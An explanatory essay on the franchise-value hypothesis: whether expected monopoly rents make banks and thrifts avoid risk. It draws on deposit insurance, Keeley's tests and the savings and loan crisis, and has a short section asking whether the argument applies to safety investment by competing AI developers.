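# Do monopoly profits make firms more careful? The franchise-value hypothesis from banking to AI safety

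## The argument in its simplest form

According to the franchise-value hypothesis, owners of a firm that expects large profits for years to come will pass up risks that could close it, because they would lose those profits. If competition reduces the profits, they have less reason to be careful. Economists developed the idea for banks, after hundreds of American banks and savings institutions became insolvent in the 1980s, and most of the evidence still comes from banking.

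If the hypothesis is right, protecting firms from competition makes them somewhat safer, and opening markets leads to lower prices but more failures. In banking this is called the competition-fragility view. The opposing competition-stability view, that more competition makes banks safer, is also supported by models and data.

### Rents and franchise value

The argument is about rent, which is profit above what a firm needs to stay in business. The profit in a company's accounts is a different figure, because it doesn't subtract the return investors could have earned elsewhere, which is a cost like wages or electricity. Suppose a bank makes $12 million, and its investors could have earned $8 million in another business of similar risk. The bank's rent is $4 million. When a market has many rivals and is easy to enter, prices tend to fall until rents disappear.

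Franchise value is the present value of a firm's expected future rents, which are the profits it expects to earn as a going concern after all costs, including the cost of capital (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, *Banks with Something to Lose*, 1996). Writers on banking also call it charter value, because a bank needs a charter, an official permission to operate, which its owners lose if the bank becomes insolvent.

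A bank's rents can come from weak competition in its market or from the bank's own advantages. For much of the twentieth century, American law kept bank holding companies from expanding across state lines, and before 1970 about two-thirds of the states also restricted branching within their borders, so many local banks had few rivals. A bank may also earn rents because it has lower costs than its rivals, or knows its long-standing borrowers better than any other lender does. Opening a market to competition erodes the rents that come from legal protection. It can do less damage to an efficient bank, which, as Demsetz and colleagues point out, may grow at the expense of badly run competitors.

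### Who pays when a gamble fails

Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose no more than they have put into it. It moves part of the business's risk onto the creditors without reducing that risk. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, ask why nobody lends $100 million to an entrepreneur who has invested $10,000. They answer that such an owner would favour projects with an enormous payoff and a tiny chance of success, since the owner keeps most of the gains and the lenders bear most of the losses. They compare this to playing poker with borrowed money. Economists call the behaviour risk-shifting.

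Ordinary lenders can protect themselves by charging more, attaching conditions or refusing the loan. Bank depositors mostly have no need to, because of deposit insurance, a government guarantee to repay them if the bank fails. The United States adopted it in 1933, after a wave of bank runs and failures. About 40% of the country's banks disappeared in four years, according to Brookings' *How does deposit insurance work* (2023). The guarantee now covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank for each type of account ownership. The FDIC, the agency that runs the scheme, reports in *What We Do* that no depositor has lost insured money since it began in 1934.

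But insured depositors have little reason to ask what their bank is doing. At his first press conference as president, before the scheme existed, Franklin Roosevelt warned that guaranteeing deposits would "put a premium on unsound banking in the future" (quoted in the textbook *Contemporary Financial Intermediation*). The problem is usually called moral hazard, which means that people take more risk when somebody else will pay for the damage.

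Suppose a bank gets nearly all its funding from insured deposits, and its owners have put in almost no money of their own. This year they can lend safely and earn a certain 4, or take a gamble with even odds of gaining 20 or losing 40. The gamble loses 10 on average (half of 20 minus half of 40), so anyone who had to bear both outcomes would refuse it.

If the gamble succeeds, the owners collect 20. If it fails, they get nothing and the insurer covers the loss of 40. The gamble is therefore worth 10 to the owners on average, compared with 4 for safe lending, so they gamble. The insurer expects to pay 20, which equals the owners' average gain of 10 plus the gamble's average net loss of 10.

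In principle the insurer could stop this by charging for the risk. A premium of 20 on every bank that gambles would turn the owners' expected gain of 10 into a loss of 10. American premiums depend partly on how risky regulators judge a bank to be. But regulators have to recognise a gamble before they can price it, and a risky loan book can look healthy until the loans go bad.

Real banks may also respond to insurance differently from the bank in the example. Axios' *Deposit insurance isn't the moral hazard you think it is* (2023) describes work by two economic sociologists, Kim Pernell and Jiwook Jung, who found evidence that a bigger government backstop reduces dangerous risk-taking. Their finding is a reason to treat the arithmetic as an account of incentives, which may or may not drive the executives who run a bank.

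### Something to lose

So far the bank has lasted a single year. Now let it continue, and let F stand for its franchise value, which the owners keep if the bank survives and lose if it fails. Safe lending gives them 4 + F. The gamble gives them an even chance of 20 + F and an even chance of nothing. Caution pays if

4 + F ≥ ½ × (20 + F),

which works out to F ≥ 12. Below 12 the owners gamble, and above it they lend safely, although the insurance and the limited liability are exactly as they were.

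Whether F reaches 12 depends on the rents. If the bank expects a rent of 4 every year and its owners discount the future at 10% a year, F is 4 ÷ 0.10 = 40, which is well above 12, so the bank is careful.

Then the government opens the market. New rivals bid up the interest paid to depositors, and every margin shrinks by 3. Safe lending now earns 1 a year, a successful gamble earns 17, and F falls to 1 ÷ 0.10 = 10. The franchise value needed for caution also rises, from 12 to 15, because a bank that lends safely always loses the 3, while a gambler loses it only when the gamble succeeds. If the gamble fails, the insurer pays the depositors anyway.

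| | Protected market | After competition |
|---|---|---|
| Sure profit this year | 4 | 1 |
| Gain if the gamble succeeds | 20 | 17 |
| Franchise value F | 40 | 10 |
| F needed for caution | 12 | 15 |
| Worth to owners if they lend safely | 44 | 11 |
| Worth to owners if they gamble | 30 | 13.5 |

In 1990, the economist Michael Keeley argued that American banks had failed in the preceding decade essentially because they gambled.

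The figure of 10 assumes safe lending in every later year, but the owners could instead plan to gamble each year until they fail. That plan makes the future worth slightly more to them, about 14.2, which is still less than 15. Suarez (1994), in *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, solved the general problem, in which a bank's value depends on the risks it will choose and those risks depend on its value. Banks in the model switch between safe lending and high risk, with little in between. In the small example, too, the bank stays careful if competition cuts margins by 2.5 but gambles if it cuts them by 2.6. Suarez suggests that this might be why widespread insolvency can appear suddenly after years of small changes in regulation and market conditions.

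The owners' own capital encourages caution just as franchise value does, since they lose both when the bank fails. Ignoring the cost of capital, owners in the protected market lend safely if their capital and franchise value total at least 12. After competition has reduced F to 10, a rule requiring owners to put in 5 of their own would restore caution. But Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz emphasise in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* that capital rules also reduce franchise value.

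### Four conditions

The example comes out as it does because four things are true in it:

1. The rents exist.
2. Failure destroys them.
3. The firm itself chooses the risk.
4. The loss at stake falls on the firm.

Economists have since gathered evidence on each of these, and none of them holds everywhere.

Rents are the easiest part of the argument to take for granted. Under perfect competition they are zero, and Suarez shows that the threat of closure then has no effect on a bank, because its owners have nothing to lose. A valuable charter doesn't prove that rents are substantial, either. *FSLIC Forbearances to Stockholders and the Value of Savings and Loan Shares* (Thomson, 1987) lists five sources of charter value for American savings institutions, including monopoly rents and the government's deposit guarantee. To the extent that a charter is valuable because it lets owners gamble with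 guaranteed money, the fear of losing it gives them little reason to stop.

The argument also requires owners to lose the rents when their bank fails, and they usually do. The FDIC most often sells a failed bank's deposits and loans to another bank, which keeps the customers while the old owners lose their stake. But regulators sometimes delay closing a bank, or rescue it. At the end of March 1985, the shares of Beverly Hills Savings and Loan were still worth $19 million, although its net worth on paper was minus $58 million and regulators were about a month from stepping in. When the FDIC bailed out Continental Illinois in 1984, it gave the old shareholders rights to buy new shares, which Thomson values at about $155 million. In the protected market of the example, owners who expected to keep half their franchise value after a failure would need an F of 24, twice the original figure, before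 caution became more profitable than risk.

The owners in the example choose the risk themselves by picking one of two options. A real bank's safety also depends on its borrowers, who decide what to do with the money, and on its managers, whose pay may reward a good year more than the bank's long-term survival. Franchise value gives the owners a motive for caution, but that motive has to influence whoever makes the decisions.

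The condition about losses needs the most care. In the example, the bank in the protected market behaves well even though the insurer pays the 40, because the event that costs the insurer 40 also costs the owners their franchise, which is worth 40 too. The two figures can easily differ. Suppose the same bank is offered a gamble that earns 20 nine times in ten and otherwise does 500 worth of damage, nearly all of it to other people. On average this gamble loses 32. But caution is worth 44 to the owners and the gamble is worth nine-tenths of 60, or 54, so they take the gamble. They would refuse only if F were at least 140, and that threshold would be the same if the damage were 5,000. If the firm could survive the disaster with its profits intact, no amount of franchise value would deter it.

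### Why people now ask this about AI developers

Competition among the handful of companies that build the most capable AI systems has raised a similar worry. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued that competitive pressure could lead such companies to invest too little in safety. Testing takes time and money, and a company that delays a release may lose the advantages of being first. They added that those advantages might be weak, which would reduce the pressure.

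Some current policy proposals could raise AI developers' rents, while others could lower them. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, wants American antitrust law to allow rival developers to test systems together, share incident reports and agree to pause development when a system crosses a danger threshold. An agreement to hold back products could also raise the rents of the companies that sign it, which is one reason antitrust authorities distrust such agreements. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* calls for closer scrutiny of mergers and for rules that could keep AI model companies out of related markets, measures that would tend to lower rents. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, defends competition on security grounds,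 arguing that competition among developers would make the United States more resilient to technological surprises.

If the franchise-value hypothesis carries over to AI, breaking up the industry or opening it to more competitors would make AI less safe, an effect that is easy to overlook. If not, tolerating a few dominant developers for safety's sake would bring the usual harms of monopoly without any gain in safety. Theory alone will not settle whether the hypothesis carries over. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models an AI provider that supplies several competing firms, and finds that competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the provider itself may invest too little.

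There are two reasons to doubt that the banking argument applies to AI. The first is that many of the potential harms from AI fall on third parties, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, so a developer may be in the position of the bank whose gamble costs other people 500.

Much of the profit at issue in AI may not exist yet. Demsetz and colleagues describe an imaginary FirstRisk Bank, which has little capital and little franchise value and lends recklessly to a technology start-up. The start-up happens to become the leader of its industry, so the bank now has a profitable customer to lose, and its owners become cautious. The bank had a reason to take risks while it only hoped for this customer relationship, and a reason to avoid them once the relationship was secure. Rents that a firm already earns are existing rents, and those it hopes to win are prospective rents.

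In the bank example, franchise value and the prize for winning have opposite effects on the owners' incentive to gamble. Suppose a successful gamble in the protected market also brings a prize worth G in future rents. The owners then lend safely only if the franchise value F is at least 12 + G, so even the bank with a franchise worth 40 gambles once the prize exceeds 28. Some models of AI races keep the two quantities separate. For example, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives each developer an enterprise value that a catastrophe would destroy and a separate prize for winning. A developer's market valuation combines them, so a high valuation alone is weak evidence that the company has reason to be careful.

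## Protected banks and the loss of their protection, 1933 to 1990

In the 1930s Congress gave American banks deposit insurance and protection from competition. The insurance made taking risks more attractive to the banks' owners, while the protection gave them future profits that they would lose if their bank failed. From the 1970s onwards the protection weakened but the insurance remained, and in the 1980s an average of almost 100 banks a year failed, the highest rate in fifty years. Much of the research on franchise value began as an attempt to find out whether the loss of protection caused these failures.

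### Where the rents came from

Regulators could refuse to charter a new bank if they thought a town already had enough, and limits on branching and interstate expansion kept existing banks out of each other's territory. A 1956 law let each state admit bank holding companies (companies that own one or more banks) from other states, but for years none did. Jayaratne reports in *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation* that as late as 1975 only 14 states let banks open branches statewide.

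Congress also limited competition on price. The Banking Act of 1933 banned interest on checking accounts and directed the Federal Reserve to cap the rates banks paid on savings, which it did through Regulation Q. Suppose a bank can lend at 8%, its running costs and cost of capital come to 2% of deposits, and competition would push the rate it pays savers up to 6%. If the ceiling is 4%, the bank earns a rent of 2% a year, or $2 million on deposits of $100 million. Banks that privately agreed to such a ceiling would have risked prosecution, and some would have cheated, but Regulation Q made the ceiling legally binding. Banks still competed for savers with convenient branches and free services, so they did not keep all of the rent.

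### How the shelter wore away

A ceiling on deposit rates produces rents for banks only while savers have nowhere better to put their money. In the 1970s, inflation pushed market interest rates above the ceilings. In 1981, three-month Treasury bills paid about 14% on average, while an ordinary savings account at a bank could pay no more than 5.25%. Money-market mutual funds, which pool savers' money and lend it for short periods to governments and companies, had no ceiling and could pass the higher rates on to savers. Banks earned a wider margin on the low-rate deposits they kept, but had more trouble retaining depositors.

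Congress voted in 1980 to phase out the ceilings, and they were gone by the mid-1980s. Demsetz and colleagues point out that ending them helped banks compete with other institutions for savings but also made them compete harder with one another. Geographic barriers were falling too. Cash machines let a bank serve a town where it had no full branch. According to Jayaratne, by 1990 every state but Hawaii let out-of-state holding companies buy local banks, and all but three allowed statewide branching.

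Meanwhile, banks were losing large business borrowers, partly because new financial products gave big companies other ways to raise money. According to an FDIC history (2024), many banks moved into commercial property lending, which was riskier, while some large ones lent to developing countries or financed takeovers that relied heavily on debt. This is a different way for competition to increase risk, because a bank that loses its safest customers can end up with riskier loans even if its owners are as cautious as before.

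### Insurance as an option

In 1977 the economist Robert Merton showed how to price deposit insurance by treating it as a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price even if it has become worth less. If an insured bank's assets turn out to be worth less than its deposits, the owners can abandon the bank, and the insurer takes the assets and pays the depositors in full. In effect, the owners have sold the assets to the insurer for the amount of the deposits.

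A put option gains value when the price of the asset swings more widely, because its holder profits from a large fall and can let the option lapse after a rise. Deposit insurance works like a put option on a bank's assets, so it is worth most to a bank with risky assets and little capital. *Pricing Deposit Insurance in the UK* (1995), a Bank of England study that applied option-pricing models to eight large British banks, found that the value of the guarantee also depends heavily on the point at which regulators step in when a bank is in trouble.

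Valuing the insurance only as an option ignores what the owners lose when the bank closes. *Deregulation and bank financial policy* (Marcus, 1984) includes that loss by counting the value of the charter. For example, a bank with assets of 100 and deposits of 95 has capital of 5. It can choose among three portfolios, each with two equally likely outcomes that average 100 a year later. The comparison below ignores interest and assumes that the owners keep the charter only if the bank survives.

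| Assets a year later | Insurer's average payment | Worth to owners with no charter value | Worth to owners with a charter worth 10 | Worth to owners with a charter worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 or 102 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| 90 or 110 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| 80 or 120 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 22.5 |

With no charter value, every extra unit the insurer expects to pay goes to the owners, so they want as much risk as possible. They prefer the safest portfolio if the charter is worth 20 and the riskiest if it is worth 10. They never choose the middle portfolio, because it has the same 50% chance of losing them the charter as the riskiest one, but a smaller expected payment from the insurer.

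Park and Peristiani, in *Are Bank Shareholders Enemies of Regulators*, express the trade-off in a formula. Let p be the chance that the bank fails, S the average shortfall that the insurer covers if it does, and C the value of the charter. Taking the risk changes the owners' wealth by

p × (S − C).

The risk costs the bank's owners money as long as the charter is worth more than the shortfall. The shortfall is 15 in the riskiest portfolio, so the bank in the example switches from the safest portfolio to the riskiest when the value of its charter falls below 15.

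Marcus concluded that the possible loss of its charter can lead a bank to be extremely cautious or to take extreme risks. In his single-period model, a charter can lose much of its value before the bank suddenly switches from caution to risk-taking. Suarez's model, which covers many years, has the same feature. Michael Keeley later used a single-period model too.

### Keeley's test

From 1935 to 1989, banks paid at most 8.3 cents per $100 of deposits for deposit insurance, however risky they were. This gave them an incentive to take risks, yet few banks failed for most of that period. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, asked why failures increased only in the early 1980s. He hypothesized that competition had eroded banks' franchise value, and that they had responded by buying riskier assets and holding less capital.

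Keeley's 1988 working paper of the same title describes the sample, 85 large bank holding companies observed from 1970 to 1986. Since nobody can observe franchise value directly, Keeley inferred it from share prices. He added the market value of a company's shares to the book value of its debts, which are mostly deposits, and divided the total by the book value of its assets. Economists call this ratio Q. If the books show assets of $500 million, and shares and debts together come to $520 million, Q is 1.04. Investors apparently think the company is worth $20 million more than the assets on its books, and Keeley treated such a difference as franchise value.

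Average Q in Keeley's sample fell sharply in the 1970s and had recovered only partly by the mid-1980s. To connect the fall with competition, he looked at changes in state law. *Sources of Bank Charter Value* (Furlong and Kwan, 2006) reports that he found Q tended to fall when states relaxed their limits on in-state branching, but found no statistically significant effect when they admitted out-of-state banks. This supports the claim that competition reduces franchise value, though less broadly than the hypothesis suggests.

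Keeley then asked whether banks with a low Q took more risk. They held less capital relative to their assets, both at market value, and paid more interest on large certificates of deposit. These certificates exceeded the insurance limit, so buyers could lose money if a bank failed and had reason to demand higher rates from banks they distrusted. The higher rates therefore indicate that buyers thought low-Q banks were riskier.

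The result for capital is partly arithmetic, because both q and the capital ratio are calculated from the share price. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 on its books and deposits of 95, and the value of its shares rises from 5 to 8. Its q rises from 1.00 to 1.03 and its capital from 5% to 7.8% of the market value of assets, without any change in what the bank does. The interest rates on certificates of deposit are better evidence because they aren't calculated from the share price.

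The timing is also a problem. Q fell mainly in the 1970s, but Furlong's *Changes in Bank Risk-Taking* (1988) showed that capital at 98 of the largest holding companies rose from less than 5% of assets in 1980 to about 6.5% in 1986. Regulators began setting numerical capital minimums in 1981, so the rise does not prove that owners had become more careful. But it rules out falling capital at the largest companies as an explanation for the failures of the mid-1980s.

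Most of the banks that failed were small, whereas Keeley studied large companies. About 120 banks failed in 1985, the most since the Great Depression, while the shares of large publicly traded banks did remarkably well, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *The Health of Banks and Thrifts* (1986). Small banks had looked healthy a few years earlier. Those with less than $100 million in assets, the great majority, earned an average return on assets of about 1.1% in 1980, a level they would not reach again until 1993, according to the FDIC. Their franchise value could still have been falling in 1980, because it depends on future profits, but most small banks had no actively traded shares that would have shown whether this was happening. Keeley's evidence therefore explains why some large companies were riskier than others better than it explains the wave of failures that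 prompted the research.

### Later tests

Demsetz and colleagues repeated the exercise for 1986 to 1994 with more than 100 holding companies. They measured risk by how much a company's share price moved from week to week, which should reflect its loans, its capital and anything it does off its balance sheet. They measured Q at the start of each year, before the price movements they wanted to explain, and controlled for each company's size and income growth in the states where it operated.

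Each additional percentage point of franchise value relative to assets was associated with about 3.6% less risk. A company with a franchise worth 5% of its assets was about 18% less risky than a similar one with no franchise value. Comparing each company only with itself in other years, which removes any permanent differences between companies, gave a smaller effect of about 2.9% per point.

Companies with a high Q spread their lending more evenly across types of borrower, but they did not lend less or avoid business loans. They also held more capital, measured at book value, which avoids most of the arithmetic problem in Keeley's result. The difference was modest. The estimates imply that if a company with no franchise value held capital of 6% of its assets, one with a franchise worth 5% of assets would hold about 6.4%.

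Other researchers found that the relationship depends on the period. *Banks' changing incentives and opportunities for risk taking* (Galloway, Lee and Roden, 1997) covers 1977 to 1994. Banks with valuable charters were careful throughout, while those with less valuable charters took significantly more risk only from about 1983 into the early 1990s. This fits Marcus's prediction that a bank can lose much of its franchise value before it starts taking more risk. It also suggests that banks needed the opportunity to take risks as well as the motive.

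Saunders and Wilson (2001), in *An Analysis of Bank Charter Value and Its Risk-Constraining Incentives*, present evidence that risky activities may themselves be a source of charter value. In an economic expansion, investors expect growth, charter values rise, and the banks with the most valuable charters find it easiest to raise new capital. High charter value and high capital then appear together for reasons other than fear of failure. They found that the relationship may reverse in contractions, which is a problem for the hypothesis because banks most need to be careful in bad times.

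Furlong and Kwan show that by the middle of 1990 the shares of more than half of publicly traded bank holding companies were worth less than the capital on their books. By the end of 2003 this was true of almost none. The rebound took place mainly at banks that survived, so it did not come from weak banks disappearing. It happened while the last barriers to interstate banking were falling, so opening a market does not have to keep franchise values low. Furlong and Kwan connect the rebound with greater efficiency and a favourable economy.

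Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, found that franchise value restrained risk less as charters regained their value, the opposite of what the franchise-value hypothesis implies. They point to higher capital, stricter supervision and investors who paid more attention to risk, all of which left less risk-taking for franchise value to restrain. A bank that is already unlikely to fail also gains little from becoming even safer.

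Park and Peristiani tried to find the point at which shareholders begin to profit from risk. They used actual failures to estimate each holding company's chance of failing from 1986 to 1992, then looked at how Q changed as that chance rose. Q fell at first, so investors valued riskier companies less. It began to rise only when the chance of failure reached about 17% a year, and only about 3% of companies were beyond that point. So even when many banks were in trouble, the shareholders of most of these companies had nothing to gain from gambling. The result supports the theory, which predicts such a turning point, but the small share of companies past it makes widespread gambling by large banks less likely.

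Managers' own interests may also have influenced how much risk banks took. Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, summarises a 1995 study by Gary Gorton and Richard Rosen, who found that well-capitalised banks chose risks that the franchise-value hypothesis cannot explain. They suggested that bad managers may take excessive risks to convince shareholders that they are good, especially when the whole industry is doing badly. But managers whose jobs and savings depend on the bank may be more cautious than its shareholders would like.

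Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1997), in *Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks*, tested the effects of franchise value and managers' interests on bank risk together. Franchise value still had an important effect after they controlled for the share of the bank that its managers owned. Managers' interests therefore seem to add to the franchise-value explanation of risk, and probably do not fully replace it.

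### What Q measures

Nearly all of these studies rely on Q, and Gan explains why it is a poor measure for banks. The market value of a bank's assets, as Gan breaks it down, is the sum of four things:

market value = book value + R + G + P.

R is the rents on the bank's existing assets, G is the rents investors expect from future growth, and P is the value of the deposit guarantee. Franchise value is R + G, but a higher P also raises Q. In the earlier example, the bank with no charter value and the riskiest portfolio has shares worth 12.5 and a book value of 5. All of the extra 7.5 comes from the insurer, but the resulting Q of 1.075 makes the bank look as if it has a substantial franchise.

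This error tends to hide the effect researchers are looking for, because it makes some of the most reckless banks look as if they have the most to lose. Economists often correct for a badly measured variable with a second variable that is related to the true quantity but not to the error. Gan argues that this remedy fails here because the guarantee is generally worth most to the banks with the least franchise value, so any variable related to franchise value is also related to the value of the guarantee.

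Bad loans distort the results in the opposite direction. Suppose some of a bank's borrowers struggle to repay and its loans lose 3 in value. Investors notice before the loss appears in the accounts, so the shares fall from 5 to about 2, and Q falls to 0.97. When the bank later reports the unpaid loans, a researcher who uses them to measure risk will find that low franchise value came before high risk, even if the bank was merely unlucky.

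Share-price movements have a similar flaw as a measure of risk. If the value of a bank's assets changes by 1, shares worth 5 move by 20%, while shares worth 2 move by 50%. A bank that has lost money therefore looks riskier even if its lending has not changed. Demsetz and colleagues still found a clear effect of franchise value after allowing for differences in capital, but the capital in a bank's accounts does not reflect losses it has yet to recognise.

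Inflation may explain some of the decline in Q during the 1970s that Keeley attributed to competition. When inflation pushes up interest rates, old fixed-rate loans lose market value while banks' accounts still show them at cost, which lowers Q even if no new competitor has appeared.

One way around the problem is to measure the source of the rents directly. The recent study *Bank Risk Taking* uses banks' power in their deposit markets, which is close to what Regulation Q once gave them by law, and finds that banks with more of this power take significantly less credit risk. Gan instead used a shock that banks had not brought on themselves, the collapse of the Texas property market in the 1980s.

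## The savings and loan crisis, 1980 to 1995

The Texas lenders that Jie Gan studied were savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took in people's savings and lent most of the money to home buyers. Thrifts across the country failed in the 1980s, soon after Congress voted to end limits on the interest they could pay savers and let them make riskier loans. But much of the industry was insolvent before most of the new rules took effect, and insolvency itself gives firms a reason to gamble. The crisis is therefore not clear evidence that competition makes firms reckless by destroying their franchise value.

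### How the thrifts became insolvent

A thrift typically made home loans at a rate fixed for decades and funded them with deposits that savers could soon withdraw. When interest rates soared around 1980, the thrift had to pay savers more, while its old mortgages earned the same. In an example from the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a $100,000 mortgage paying 8% might have been worth only $80,000 to a buyer, while the thrift still owed its depositors the full $100,000.

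The savings and loan industry made $781 million in 1980, then lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. *Looting* (Akerlof and Romer, 1993) reports that the industry's assets were worth over $100 billion less than its debts at the start of the decade. By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with about a third of the industry's assets were insolvent even in their own accounts, which still listed old mortgages at face value.

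A national commission later estimated that closing those thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. Their insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), had $6.3 billion. The Reagan administration opposed spending public money on the problem, and many officials believed the losses would disappear once interest rates fell. So most of the insolvent thrifts stayed open.

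### New powers and lenient accounts

Congress tried to help the industry return to profit. The 1980 law that began to phase out the deposit-rate ceilings also raised deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 per account and let federally chartered thrifts finance property development. A 1982 law removed their limit on loan size relative to property value, so they could lend a developer the full appraised value of a project. Texas, California and Florida gave the thrifts they chartered some of the broadest powers in the country.

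The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated thrifts, cut the minimum capital requirement from 5% of insured deposits to 3% and gave new thrifts twenty years to reach it. According to the FDIC, the owners of a new thrift could put in $2 million and have $1.3 billion in assets by the end of the first year. The Bank Board also dropped a rule that had required at least 400 shareholders, so a single property developer could own a thrift outright.

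Lenient accounting made weak thrifts look stronger. Akerlof and Romer give the example of a thrift that takes over a failing rival for nothing. The rival owes its depositors $3.8 billion and holds mortgages with a face value of $4 billion, which would sell for only $3 billion because interest rates have risen. The buyer records the $800 million gap between the deposits and the mortgages' market value as an asset called goodwill, and writes it off over forty years at $20 million a year. But it counts the $1 billion difference between the mortgages' market value and face value as income over about seven years, at $143 million a year. With interest rates at 10%, the takeover costs the buyer $80 million a year, yet its reported profit rises by $43 million a year, which it can pay out as dividends.

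Investors discounted the capital reported in such accounts. Thomson estimated that at 43 thrifts with traded shares, an extra dollar of reported capital added only 40 cents to the shares' market value in spring 1984. By early 1986, after interest rates had fallen, it added 82 cents.

Supervision was weakest while the industry was growing fastest. In 1984 the Bank Board paid its examiners about $24,800 on average, compared with $32,500 at the FDIC, and thrifts often hired away the experienced ones. When the Bank Board's south-western district moved its headquarters from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983, examinations in the district fell by a third.

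### Growth, collapse and clean-up

Thrifts' total assets grew by 56% between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, more than twice as fast as those of banks. Much of the money came through brokers, who gathered savings from across the country and placed them with thrifts that paid high rates. Empire Savings and Loan in Texas grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million in two years, and failed in March 1984. Regulators then restricted the growth of thrifts with too little capital, but many had already made the loans that would ruin them.

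Falling interest rates had returned many traditional thrifts to profit by 1983. The later failures came mainly from loans to property developers, especially in the south-west, which was hurt by the collapse in oil prices in 1986. By the end of that year FSLIC was insolvent. Congress let it borrow money in 1987, but far too little to close all the failed thrifts. In August 1989 Congress abolished FSLIC and the Bank Board and set up the Resolution Trust Corporation to close or sell failed thrifts and dispose of their assets.

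From 1986 to 1995, the two agencies dealt with 1,043 failed thrifts holding $519 billion in assets. Curry and Shibut's *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* puts the total cost at $152.9 billion. Taxpayers paid $123.8 billion of that, and the thrift industry paid the rest. These figures exclude 249 failures from 1980 to 1985, which the FDIC estimates cost about $12 billion more.

### Gambling for resurrection

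Economists usually attribute the growth of these losses to the incentives of owners who have nothing left to lose. Suppose a thrift has assets of 90 and insured deposits of 100. If regulators close it today, the insurer pays 10 and the owners get nothing. If the thrift stays open for a year and lends safely, it will still have assets of 90, ignoring interest, and the owners will still get nothing.

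The owners could instead try what is called gambling for resurrection, by putting money into a property project with a one-in-four chance of gaining 30 and a three-in-four chance of losing 30. On average the project loses 15. If it succeeds, the thrift has 120 and the owners keep 20, so the gamble is worth 5 to them on average. If it fails, the thrift has 60 and the insurer must pay 40. The insurer's expected bill rises from 10 to 30. Of the extra 20, 5 goes to the owners and the other 15 covers the project's expected loss.

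Franchise value can still make an insolvent thrift careful, if regulators give it time to recover. Let F be the value of its future rents, and suppose that the first 10 of them go to fill the hole in its accounts. Safe lending is then worth F − 10 to the owners. If they gamble, they have one chance in four of 20 + F, and regulators close the thrift if they lose. They lend safely if

F − 10 ≥ ¼ × (20 + F),

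which works out to F ≥ 20. Two thrifts with the same hole in their accounts can therefore behave in opposite ways. One with good prospects protects them, and one with poor prospects takes the largest gamble it can find.

That result depends on what the owners expect regulators to do. If regulators will close any thrift that is still insolvent at the end of the year, safe lending is worth nothing to the owners, however large F is. The gamble is worth 5 + F/4, so a higher franchise value makes gambling more attractive. A threat to close insolvent firms encourages caution among owners of solvent firms, but it can encourage owners of insolvent firms to gamble unless regulators act at once.

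### Looting

Akerlof and Romer thought that gambling could not explain the behavior of many thrifts. A lender who hopes a loan will pay off wants to know who the borrower is, but some thrifts kept hardly any records of their loans and did not ask borrowers to fill in an application. Akerlof and Romer argued that the owners of such thrifts were looting them, taking out as much money as they could and leaving the insurer with the debts, with no hope or intention that the thrift would recover.

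In their model, V is what a thrift is really worth to honest owners, and M is the most the owners can take out of it, minus the expected penalty for any lawbreaking. When M is greater than V, owners take M and let the thrift fail. If a thrift is worth 5 but lenient accounting rules let its owners pay themselves 8, they gain 3 by bankrupting it. The insurer can lose far more than the owners gain, because owners who plan to default no longer care how badly the thrift invests.

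Property development loans were well suited to this. In an example from the FDIC, a developer asks for $1 million for two years. The thrift lends $1.28 million and pays itself the extra $280,000 as interest and fees. It reports a healthy income although the developer has paid nothing, and the loan cannot default until the two years end. At Empire, developers and owners traded land among themselves at rising prices, which a friendly appraiser could then cite to support even larger loans.

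Franchise value should deter looting even more than gambling, because a looter is certain to lose it, while a gambler loses it only if the gamble fails. Akerlof and Romer write that ending limits on deposit rates removed the "last vestige of franchise value" that had helped prevent looting. In their terms, losses on old mortgages and then competition reduced V, while lenient accounting and weak supervision increased M.

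It is hard to say how much looting took place. Akerlof and Romer listed about 100 thrifts where investigators most strongly suspected fraud, and found that resolving them had cost about $54 billion. But some of that money was probably lost before any fraud began, and other looting may never have been discovered.

Two economists who commented on the paper had doubts about the motive. Robert Hall noted that it had little evidence on how much money the owners took, so some of them may have been carried away by a frenzy of bad lending. Gregory Mankiw pointed out that an owner who gambles also has a reason to loot, in case the gamble fails. He added that if oil prices had doubled in 1986 instead of halving, people might now admire the same Texas owners for their foresight. Careless paperwork is harder to explain as a gamble, but many of the bad loans are consistent with either gambling or looting.

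### The Texas test

To test whether franchise value affected thrifts' behavior, Jie Gan compared 259 Texas thrifts that faced the same shock but different amounts of local competition. Mortgage lending was a local business, so the number of thrifts in a town is a reasonable measure of competition. In 1984, before the shock, thrifts with fewer local rivals earned more. The estimate for urban areas implies that a thrift with three rivals in its town earned about 1.6 percentage points less on its assets than one with none. But the number of rivals and the other factors in the analysis together explained only about 6% of the differences in urban thrifts' profits, so other things mattered much more.

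Then oil prices fell, and a new federal tax law made property a less attractive investment. By the end of 1987, house prices in Houston were more than 30% below their 1984 level. Texas thrifts went from an average profit of 0.22% of assets in 1984 to a loss of the same size in 1986. They were earning no monopoly profits at the time, but those with few local rivals could still expect good profits if they survived. The theory predicts that these thrifts would become more careful and the others more reckless.

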